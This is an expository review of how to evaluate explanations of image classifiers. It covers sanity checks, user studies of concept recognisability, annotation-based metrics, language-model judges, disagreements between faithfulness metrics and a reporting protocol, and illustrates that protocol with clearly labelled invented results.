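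Passing any version of the test is necessary but not sufficient. A picture of random noise generated from the network's weights would change completely with every new set of weights, but it would explain nothing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also presents the original test as a necessary condition. However, a map has to change only if the network's behaviour does, so researchers should report how much the network's outputs changed at each step.

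### What a failure rules out

Guided Backprop passes DiFull and fails the original weight test, while Grad-CAM does the reverse, so neither test can replace the other. Because Grad-CAM fails DiFull, its maps cannot be assumed to show only pixels that can affect the output. Guided Backprop's failure on the weight test makes it unsuitable for finding faults in what a network has learned, at least on tasks like those where its maps stayed the same.

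A low score against object boxes rules out much less, because the network may rely on the background. It still rules out using the map to locate objects. An error on a handcrafted network shows that the method doesn't always handle the mechanism built into it correctly, provided the answer key divides credit as the user intends.

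## Do better scores mean that people understand the model better?

Researchers can compute most of the scores described so far without showing anyone an explanation, but two other properties depend on people. A concept is recognisable if people can tell what its example images have in common. An explanation is useful, in the sense tested here, if it helps people predict what the model will do. A concept can be recognisable without being useful. For example, people may recognise a zebra's stripes but still be unable to predict how the classifier would label a striped sofa.

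### Can people recognise the concepts?

Researchers measure recognisability with several tasks. In an odd-one-out task, participants see several images that strongly activate a concept and one image that does not, and try to pick out the one that does not. In a naming task, they describe the concept in a word or two, and researchers check whether different people choose similar names. In a matching task, they decide which group of examples a new image region belongs to.

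Grobrügge and colleagues used matching and naming to compare HU-MCD with ACE and MCD. Each of 41 participants saw photographs with one region highlighted, next to five groups of example images for concepts of the same class. They could match the region to up to three groups, or none. They also marked which groups showed a recognisable concept and named those concepts. The researchers compared the names using the cosine similarity of their word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings.

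| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts recognisable and given a unique name | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD did best on every measure. Participants called half of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched fewer than a third of the regions, because the concepts within a class looked alike. One task is not enough, because rating each concept by itself would not have revealed this similarity.

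The matching percentages are hard to interpret because the chance level depends on how the study counted answers with more than one choice. One random choice would be right 20% of the time, but three would include the right group 60% of the time. The study also excluded participants who scored below 20%, which raises the averages.

Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the clearer concepts to the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines made by people. HU-MCD's advantage may therefore come largely from this second network. A method that grouped the same segments by appearance, without using the classifier, might do just as well in this study.

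### An automatic score for consistency

User studies are slow, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues proposed an automatic substitute, the C²-score, which measures whether the image regions that activate a concept resemble one another. An older approach compares these regions with object parts that people have outlined, but the outlines do not cover every concept a network may learn. For example, the FaCT models had concepts for ships' masts, helmets and grass, which the annotators had not outlined.

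The C²-score uses the features of DINOv2 instead. Let Hₚ(I) be the DINOv2 features at pixel p of image I, and let Attₚ be the share of the concept's attribution that falls on that pixel. The weighted average

E(I) = Σₚ Attₚ Hₚ(I)

describes what the concept responds to in the image. The concept's consistency is then

Σ S_I S_J cos(E(I), E(J)), summed over all pairs of different images,

where S_I is image I's share of the concept's total activation. The C²-score is the average consistency of the concepts minus that of a "random" concept, which has a random attribution map on every image.

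The subtraction matters because photographs of one class resemble each other whichever parts are compared. The random concept had a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 on average within a single class. Without the subtraction, a method such as CRAFT, which extracts concepts one class at a time, would look consistent whatever concepts it found.

The formula also slightly penalizes rare concepts. Because it leaves out the pairing of each image with itself, a concept that is equally active on n images cannot score above 1 − 1/n. The study included concepts with as few as five images, for which the maximum is 0.8.

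Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the C²-score with ratings from 38 volunteers, who had rated on a five-point scale how interpretable various concepts were. For each volunteer, they calculated the rank correlation between the ratings of late-layer concepts and the C²-scores. The correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

This is encouraging, but the paper acknowledges that the study was designed to compare FaCT's concepts with single channels of the network, not to test the score. The channels had much lower C²-scores, and people found them much harder to interpret. If the correlations include both groups, these differences could account for much of the agreement. Measuring the correlation among FaCT's concepts alone would be a stricter test.

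The same study tested whether attribution maps make concepts easier to interpret. Some volunteers saw a concept's images with maps and others saw them without. Ratings for early-layer concepts were about 0.5 points higher with maps. But the paper's detailed comparison covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Concepts selected for low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them, even without maps, so the selection may explain part of that increase.

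### Can people predict the model's output?

For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 125 people, recruited online, to predict a model's output with the help of explanations. Those who saw explanations with eight concepts averaged 64.8% correct (standard deviation 23.9 points), against 60.0% (30.2 points) for those who saw example images instead. Even if each condition had a separate group of 62 people, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 points, as large as the difference. The study gives little reason to think that concepts helped more than examples.

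Longer explanations were harder to use. Participants recognised 71.7% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation had eight concepts and 56.8% when it had 32, and most wanted no more than 32. The sparse autoencoders tested on DINOv2 probably activate about 200 concepts for a single patch, so their explanations would need shortening before being shown to people.

Studies of attribution maps had already given mixed results. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), found that maps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier with a simple bias but did not help them understand failures on ImageNet. HIVE (2022), a framework for user studies, tested whether explanations help people tell a model's correct predictions from its mistakes. Participants tended to trust even incorrect predictions. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution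 methods*, Nguyen and colleagues found that seeing maps helped people classify images no more than seeing similar training images did, and that automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with how accurately people and the classifier performed together.

An automatic score can agree with human performance when it fits the question. Infidelity agreed with human performance in the experiment with pictures and captions, where the researchers had matched the perturbation to the participants' task.

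In the HU-MCD results, ACE did worse than MCD on C-Insertion, but participants matched ACE's concepts more accurately. Using C-Insertion to choose the method with the more recognisable concepts would therefore have led to the wrong choice between the two. The results are compatible because C-Insertion does not measure how easily people can tell concepts apart. Three methods are also too few to estimate a correlation between C-Insertion scores and matching accuracy.

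### Comparing explanations with human annotations

Checking explanations against annotated images is cheaper than running a user study. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) proposed three metrics for doing this in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and applied them to post-hoc concept bottleneck models. To build such a model, researchers start with a trained network, learn a vector for each labelled concept as in TCAV, and fit a new linear layer that predicts the class from the concept scores. If uⱼ is an image's score for concept j and θⱼₖ is that concept's weight for class k, the concept contributes θⱼₖuⱼ to the class score.

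The global importance metric compares a class's weights with the annotations:

cos(θₖ, tₖ),

where θₖ lists the weights of all the concepts for class k and tₖ lists how far each concept applies to the class according to the annotators, from 0 to 1. The other two metrics examine the l concepts that contribute most to an individual prediction:

existence = share of these concepts that are present in the image,

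location = share whose marked centre lies in the concept's most active region.

Aysel and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on the CUB bird dataset with 112 concepts, such as "striped wing". Many global importance scores were close to zero or negative. The concept that contributed most to each prediction was present in the image for 49.3% of all test images and 55.4% of those that the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

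These results may be better than they look, because a classifier can use the absence of a concept as evidence. If the redstart's score for "white throat" is negative and so is the class's weight for it, their product is positive, and the missing white throat counts in favour of "redstart". The existence metric counts this as an error. This may be why ranking concepts by uⱼ alone, which favours concepts the model detects, raised existence to 84.3%. Still, an explanation that lists "white throat" without saying it is absent would mislead readers.

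Global importance has a similar problem. Suppose a class has 25 of 100 concepts, and the classifier gives each of these a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of −1. This is a sensible rule, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the annotations is only 25/(10 × 5) = 0.5.

Aysel and colleagues also calculated the metric for each concept across all classes, and "black eye colour" scored −0.63. Adding the same number to every class's weight for a concept changes the score, which is a cosine, but not the predicted probabilities. If most of the species have black eyes, adding a large enough number would bring the score close to 1.

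The location results should be compared with a chance level. CUB marks the centres of 12 body parts, which the researchers linked to 89 of the concepts. They checked whether the centre of the linked body part fell inside the most active region of the concept's map, using three region sizes.

| Size of region | Centre inside, top concept | Centre inside, random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13.3% | 8.3% |
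| 1/4 of the image | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 of the image | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps were therefore only slightly better than random regions. Their developers also noticed that the map for "grey leg" could cover a bird's whole body. This is stronger evidence against the explanations than the other two metrics provide, because a missing concept cannot explain the result when the concept is visible in the image. Aysel and colleagues call the metrics sanity checks and note that they do not measure usefulness directly.

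### A different labelled dataset gives a different explanation

Annotations cover only the concepts and images that someone chose to include. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by using two labelled datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene.

They first fitted a simple linear model that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts in each image. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was also important for cornfields with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and only 0.5% of ADE20K's, so a coincidence between dogs and fields may have had more influence in Pascal.

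The choice of dataset also affected NetDissect, which labels each neuron with the concept that best matches where it is active. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One was labeled "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal.

The researchers then learned TCAV concept vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, although each detected its concept fairly well in its own dataset. The two vectors might still score images similarly, because if activations hardly vary in most directions, large differences between the vectors in those directions would have little effect on the scores. Applying the Pascal vectors to ADE20K images, and the ADE20K vectors to Pascal images, would test this more directly.

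Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data, and only concepts that are easy to learn, because a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first finding a toilet if toilets are harder to detect than bathrooms. On a scale adjusted for how common each label is, the median detection score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. The comparison favours the classes because a network was trained to recognise them, while the concept detectors were linear models added to a network trained on ImageNet. A network could also use rough signs of a toilet to recognise a bathroom, even if it can't detect toilets reliably.

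Automatic methods can extract concepts without labels, but naming or scoring those concepts requires labels. For example, the ADE20K coverage scores for sparse autoencoders could change if researchers used a dataset with different labels.

### Language models as judges

Some researchers now ask multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, to rate explanations. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) first collected human preferences to test such judges. Each of its 900 items showed a photograph, its true class, and the prediction and top five concepts from each of two concept bottleneck models. For each item, three people chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad, which gave 2,700 judgments.

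The three people often disagreed, but they agreed more than chance would predict, so there is a shared preference to learn from. After the researchers merged the two kinds of tie, leaving three possible answers, all three people gave the same answer on 31% of items and three different answers on 12%. Random choices would have given 11% and 22%.

The automatic judge is a council of five open-weight models. Each model rates an explanation from 1 to 9, and the council rescales the total to run from 0 to 1:

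(sum of the five ratings − 5) / 40.

Where people had a clear preference, the council agreed with it 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 63.3% for the best single model. When the test included ties, agreement was 56.9%, compared with 34.9% by chance. Much of this drop occurs because two sums of five ratings are seldom equal, so the council rarely predicts a tie. A council that matched 70.7% of the 619 clear preferences and none of the 172 ties would score 55%.

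Karadag and colleagues also report 83.3% agreement where people were unanimous. The three datasets' percentages (66.7%, 88.9% and 88.9%) fit 4 of 6, 8 of 9 and 8 of 9 comparisons, so this result probably rests on 24 comparisons from eight photographs. It suggests that clearer cases are easier for the council, but the figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Karadag and colleagues also used the same human preferences when deciding to use a 1–9 scale and to sum the ratings. This probably matters little, since summed ratings reached 67.3% on both of the other scales they tried.

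They rejected a simpler design in which each judge compares two explanations directly, because swapping the order of the explanations changed the answer in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the model. Rating each explanation separately avoids this order effect.

The resulting leaderboard ranks a model called CaBM first and V2C-CBM last on birds and ImageNet, but the human study included neither. CaBM bases its predictions on written captions, so the council may judge its explanations differently from those used to test the council. Three of the five people who developed CBX-Bench also developed CaBM, which makes it more important to check this result with people.

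Agreement can also depend on the quality being judged. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used one language model to rate explanations that four others wrote for their own image classifications. It rated each explanation on nine qualities, such as conciseness and whether every claim was visible in the image. Three researchers also rated 192 of the explanations. The rank correlation between the researchers' average rating and the model's rating was above 0.60 for six of the nine qualities.

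The shortfall on the other three could come from ratings that barely vary rather than from careless judging. When nearly all ratings are the same, a few small disagreements can lower a rank correlation a great deal. Conciseness, for instance, averaged at least 4.8 out of 5 for every type of explanation. A quality that varies so little is also of little use for choosing between explanations.

Correct classification was most closely linked to the rating for whether the explanation named features that separate the predicted class from the alternatives. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that models which find such features classify correctly and explain well. The judge may also have contributed to the link, because it was given the photograph and the predicted class and could lower its rating when it recognized that the class was wrong. It had no access to the computation that produced the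 prediction.

### What if the model doesn't reason as people do?

A score based on human approval may favour explanations that match what people expect. For the classifier that recognises huskies by snow, an explanation that lists "snow" is correct, while one that lists "pointed ears" and "grey fur" is false but sounds more sensible. A judge who sees only the photograph, the class and the concepts will probably prefer the false one. A researcher who selects methods by that preference will be less likely to discover the classifier's mistake.

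Under the CBX-Bench instructions, judges assess whether concepts are relevant to the predicted class and, under "faithfulness", whether the weights reflect plausible importance. This is plausibility as this report uses the term, because the judges cannot check what the model computes. Karadag and colleagues accept that a high rank does not prove an explanation faithful. V2C-CBM was the most accurate of the five models on ImageNet but had the lowest explanation score. Its explanations may be poor, or they may correctly identify concepts that work well for the classifier but seem irrelevant to people.

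*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) notes a similar problem with attribution maps, which scored well on tests such as foreground overlap before sanity checks revealed faults.

Recognisability tests are less likely than relevance ratings to penalise a method for finding something unexpected. HU-MCD's concepts for the tailed frog class included human hands, which participants could match and name as easily as a frog's leg, so the study did not penalise the method for them. Someone rating relevance might well have marked the hands down, although an auditor hopes to find concepts of this kind. Recognisability tests do penalise concepts that have no simple name, and a network may use many of those.

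Researchers could measure the bias directly with a classifier trained to use a known shortcut. They would show the judges one explanation that names the shortcut and another that names the features people expect. If the judges prefer the expected features, researchers can't use their ratings to tell whether an explanation is faithful, even if the judges agree closely.

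## What should one do when the metrics disagree?

Automatic metrics disagree with one another, as human judges do. For example, two faithfulness tests can rank the same attribution methods in opposite orders on the same images. The remedy depends on whether the tests measure different properties, use different settings or cover too few images.

### How often do rankings conflict?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested removal metrics on a small network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 86% accuracy. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. Gradient times Input did best when they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, but it came last when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. The edge detector was one of the two best in that second test.

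They suggest two causes. Painting a plain area with the average colour removes little information, so the second test favours maps that give plain areas low scores. Gradient times Input also gives some pixels negative scores, and removing those first did worse than removing pixels at random. This problem disappeared on images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less. It probably arose because removing evidence against a class can hardly raise a probability that is already above 0.99, as it was for 59% of the images.

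*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) found similar conflicts on a much larger scale. Its LATEC benchmark applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness. The table gives the ranks of four methods on images for six of these metrics (1 is best, 17 is worst).

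| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | IROF | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| LRP Attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 6 |

Someone who used only ROAD would recommend LRP Attention, a version of LRP for transformers, while someone who used only sufficiency would rank it last. Across all eleven metrics, its ranks have a standard deviation of 6.0, more than the 4.9 expected if the ranks were random.

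Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks. The ranks of Occlusion, Gradient times Input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) did so in only about 27% of cases. But random ranks would pass this test about 10% of the time at the significance level used, and a test based on 3 to 11 metrics can easily miss real agreement. The result therefore indicates weak agreement rather than none.

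LATEC reports that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested eight methods on six network architectures and four datasets, and found that rankings can differ between settings. Its rankings were consistent only across checkpoints of the same training run. LATEC averages over many settings, which may explain part of the difference. A published ranking is therefore not a safe substitute for a test on one's own network.

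More recent studies outside image classification also find partial agreement. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of document-understanding models, reports rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness metric and several others, but none between infidelity and the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a new metric and faithfulness correlation, the score called µFidelity above, in one comparison. The correlation was 0.45 when the metrics ranked four methods on a single dataset, model and data split, which is the more relevant comparison for somebody choosing a method.

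### Three ways to reverse a ranking

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which three faithfulness metrics each give a different explanation the best score. A model has four input features and an output of 20. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Explanation A gives these numbers as its attributions, while B and C each rank a feature other than feature 1 highest.

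| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The metrics disagree because they measure different things. All the numbers are exact, so more data would not change that. Infidelity here measures how well the attributions predict the effect of removing one feature, and A's do so perfectly. Features 3 and 4 have little effect separately, but removing both lowers the output by 19, so C wins on comprehensiveness. B wins on sufficiency because its two features preserve the most output by themselves.

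Changing a setting within one metric can also reverse the ranking. If comprehensiveness removes only the top feature, A scores 12 and C scores 2. If it removes the top two, A scores 14 and C scores 19. Picard and colleagues found that the value used to replace removed features also greatly changed rankings under Deletion.

Noise is the third cause. If one method beats another on 60% of all photographs, the worse method still wins on most of the photographs in about 25% of random samples of 11, and in about 2% of random samples of 101.

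A researcher can look for the cause of a disagreement by repeating the comparison, first with more images and training runs. If the cause is noise, the disagreement should shrink. If it remains, the next step is to give both metrics the same replacement value, number of removed features and output (logit or probability). If they still disagree, they probably measure different properties.

### Choosing a metric by what the explanation claims

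Shanklin and colleagues argue that many conflicts between faithfulness metrics are of this last kind. They describe eight metrics using the same three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The metrics then fall into three groups:

- Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the attributions predict changes in the output.
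- Comprehensiveness, AOPC and a metric called PGI test whether the output depends on the marked features.
- Sufficiency, Insertion and a metric called PGU test whether the marked features are enough, or whether changing the others leaves the output alone.

Shanklin and colleagues consider two other possible sources of conflict. Researchers might disagree about what faithfulness is, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. The paper rejects the first because all eight metrics judge an explanation by comparing the model's outputs on different inputs, and the second because each metric defines a different quantity, even when calculated exactly. Their own view is that the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims.

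The argument against the first source is weaker than the one against the second. Their framework admits only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs, which excludes retraining tests such as ROAR and the view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal steps. Selecting metrics this way therefore removes some of the disagreement about what faithfulness means. However, they limit their conclusion to attributions and selected features, and leave open whether choices such as the replacement value are part of the question or part of how it is measured.

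One recommendation is to justify each part of the metric by the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that apply to it. For example, lenders in the United States must send rejected applicants a notice stating the main reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy borrowing together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and borrowing, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting an error in either the credit history or the borrowing record would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

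If the notice is meant to help applicants find such errors, this counts against ranking reasons by Shapley value. Single changes are not always the right measure either, because ranking by them misses redundant causes, as Occlusion does.

Someone auditing a husky classifier has to choose between asking whether it would fail without snow and asking whether snow alone can make it predict "husky". They could not answer either question from a combined score.

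The main objection to ranking methods by their average position over many metrics is that the average depends on how many metrics test each property. If eight of eleven metrics test dependence and three test sufficiency, the average mostly reflects dependence, only because researchers have invented more metrics for it. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting the average, median and standard deviation of the ranks, which at least reveals conflicts between metrics.

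### How to test a metric

Consistency across images is one requirement. Tomsett and colleagues rank the attribution methods separately for each image, then calculate Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give about 0. The highest value they found was 0.48, well below the 0.65 under which researchers often call ratings unreliable. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was unusually consistent. An easy control can therefore make a metric look more reliable, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) leaves its random baseline out when averaging correlations between metrics.

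A low alpha does not mean that the average ranking is unreliable. Treating alpha as the typical correlation between two images' rankings, a standard formula gives the approximate reliability of an average over n images:

nα / (1 + (n − 1)α).

Tomsett and colleagues found α = 0.13 when they used random replacement colours and no edge detector, which makes this 0.60 for 10 images and 0.94 for 100. Such a metric can be good enough for choosing a method for general use, but it is little help in deciding which method gives the best map of a particular photograph.

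*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising alpha by changing how the classifier is trained. This may help in designing benchmarks, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

MetaQuantus, the tool that Klotz and colleagues used to rate versions of IROF, tests whether a metric stays steady under slight noise and reacts to disruptive noise. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) explains that MetaQuantus checks both properties in the metric's scores and again in its ranking of methods, then averages the four results. A metric that always returned the same scores would get 1 for steadiness and 0 for reaction each time, for an average of 0.5. Compared with that, the IROF ratings of 0.58 to 0.75 look less impressive.

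Klotz and colleagues recommend computing several metrics, rating them with MetaQuantus and using the most reliable ones to choose an explanation method. In their tests, robustness and randomisation metrics were steadier than faithfulness and localisation metrics. Reliability is a good reason to choose between two metrics for the same claim, but a steady robustness score cannot replace a less steady faithfulness score, because the two measure different properties.

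Agreement between metrics does not show that they are right. LATEC's three complexity metrics, which are supposed to measure how concise a map is, agreed almost perfectly. Yet they rated Grad-CAM and similar maps as complex, although these maps usually highlight one compact region. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the fact that all three metrics treat every pixel separately and ignore whether the marked pixels form a group.

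Another check is to compare explanations with random ones. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues that compares metrics by how often they give a faithful explanation a better score than a random one. The spread of the random scores matters as well as their average. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports average rank correlations of about 0.3 on data with 11 chemical features, against about 0 for random attributions. For a single random ranking of 11 features, the standard deviation of this correlation is also about 0.3. An average of 0.3 over many inputs is therefore good evidence that the explanations beat chance, but a correlation of 0.3 on a single input is not good evidence.

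### Random directions and false discoveries

Concept vectors need the same control, because some random directions will appear important if a researcher tests enough of them. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) compares each candidate's TCAV score with those of random directions. The p-value is the share of random directions that score at least as high.

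Suppose a dictionary has ten concepts with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03, 0.04, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A cut-off of 0.05 accepts six of them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead compares the jth smallest p-value with

0.05 × j / 10,

and accepts every concept up to the last one that meets its limit. The fourth limit is 0.020, so 0.018 passes. The fifth is 0.025, which 0.03 exceeds, and no later p-value passes. The procedure therefore accepts four concepts. If the tests are independent, it keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%.

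The number of random directions limits how small a p-value can be. Counting the candidate itself as one of the random draws is safer, because then no p-value is exactly zero. With 99 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is then 0.01. For a dictionary of 20 concepts, the first Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 0.0025, so a concept needs at least 399 random directions to pass alone.

Janik and Sankaran found that TCAV scores often suit this test poorly, because along some directions every image of a class has a positive gradient. At the penultimate layer, TCAV scores are always 0 or 1. They instead used the standard deviation of the gradient scores across images, and estimated the random distribution from the candidates themselves. In a simulation with three classes and 500 random directions in a layer of 20 neurons, their method found directions that matched the class boundaries.

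That estimate assumes that most candidates are unimportant, which is reasonable for 500 random directions but not for concepts that an extraction method such as CRAFT has already selected. At the penultimate layer, the standard deviation of a logit's gradient would also be zero, so a researcher could use the average size of the contribution uᵢ(vᵢ·w) instead.

Uniformly random directions are also an easy control to beat, because they mostly miss the few directions in which activations vary a lot. A stricter control uses random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. If a direction passes this control, the classifier responds unusually strongly to it, but the direction may still not correspond to one recognisable concept.

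### Tuning a method to its metric

Researchers can improve a method's score by trying many settings and reporting the best result. If 20 versions of a method are equally good and random error gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 20 will look about 0.037 better than average. This would be an unfair advantage over a rival method with only one version. Researchers can remove the advantage by choosing the settings on one set of images and reporting results on another.

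*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) takes this precaution. It uses validation images to choose layers and other settings, including whether to ignore the signs of attributions, and does the same for the competing methods. However, it makes these choices with the same metrics it later uses for evaluation. Testing on new images guards against settings that scored well by chance, but not against a bias in the metric. For example, blurring a map tends to improve its ROAD score, so a researcher who tuned the amount of blur on ROAD would probably see the same gain on new images.

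The problem is greater when a method trains directly on the metric. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce attribution maps that rank pixels well for removal tests, and it does especially well on Deletion. To show that the gains are not artefacts of this objective, it also reports ROAD, another metric called MAS and a comparison with object outlines. ROAD is useful but is still a removal test, and the comparison with outlines tests plausibility more than faithfulness. A stronger check would use a network whose relevant features are known, or ask people to predict a network's outputs.

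*Learn to Rank* also averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. Averaging makes it harder to pick a replacement that favours one method, but it can hide cases where the ranking of methods reverses from one replacement to another, so papers should also report the three separate scores.

### A protocol for comparing two extraction methods

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting five choices in attribution studies: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path between reference and input, the distribution of changes, and the rule for passing scores back through the network. A comparison of concept methods also has to fix the layer and the number of concepts.

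The table applies these requirements to a comparison of NMF with a TopK sparse autoencoder, for photographs that a ResNet50 labels "shovel".

| Item to report | Choice in this comparison |
|---|---|
| Question | How closely can five concepts reproduce the "shovel" logit? |
| Layer | Penultimate |
| Number of concepts | 20 for NMF, 2,000 for the autoencoder, five used per photograph |
| Selection | The five whose removal changes the logit most |
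| Replacement value | Zero and the average, reported separately |
| Seeds | Five independent starts for each method |
| Random control | 20 and 2,000 random vectors, with newly fitted coefficients |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the difference, over photographs and seeds |

The question comes first because it determines the metric. C-Deletion would be a poor choice, since it can improve when a dictionary misses a concept. For a photograph x, the error here is

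|f(x) − b − Σ cᵢ − R|,

where the sum covers the contributions of the five selected concepts and b is the constant term. R stands for everything omitted, including what the dictionary fails to rebuild. It is zero in one version, and in the other it is the average contribution of those parts over other shovel photographs.

Next, the researcher tunes both methods on a separate set of photographs, with the same number of attempts for each, and trains the final versions from five independent starts. Both methods then explain the same 500 new photographs. To calculate the interval, the researcher repeatedly resamples both the photographs and the training runs, because resampling only the photographs would ignore the autoencoder's variation between runs.

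The results below are invented, to show how to read them. Lower is better.

| Average error in the logit | Omitted parts at zero | Omitted parts at average |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 20 random vectors | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 random vectors | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| NMF | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Autoencoder | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| NMF minus autoencoder (95% interval) | 0.6 (0.3 to 0.9) | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) |

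Both methods clearly beat the random vectors. The two random controls differ because it is easier to find five good vectors among 2,000 than among 20, and the autoencoder has the same advantage over NMF. When omitted parts are set to zero, the autoencoder leads NMF by 0.6, but up to 0.5 of that might come from having more vectors to choose from. When omitted parts are set to their average, the interval for this lead includes zero, so the experiment does not show which method better explains what distinguishes one shovel photograph from another.

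The researcher should report the scores from both metrics instead of averaging them, and limit the claim to the tested settings. For example, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) states that its evaluation of attribution maps uses a grey replacement and ignores signs, and it interprets its scores as faithfulness under that protocol only.

A low error also does not mean that the five concepts are informative, since a single "shovel" concept along the class weights could also achieve a low error. To find out whether the concepts help people, the researcher needs a second test, such as the matching task used for HU-MCD, and should report its result separately even if it favours the other method.
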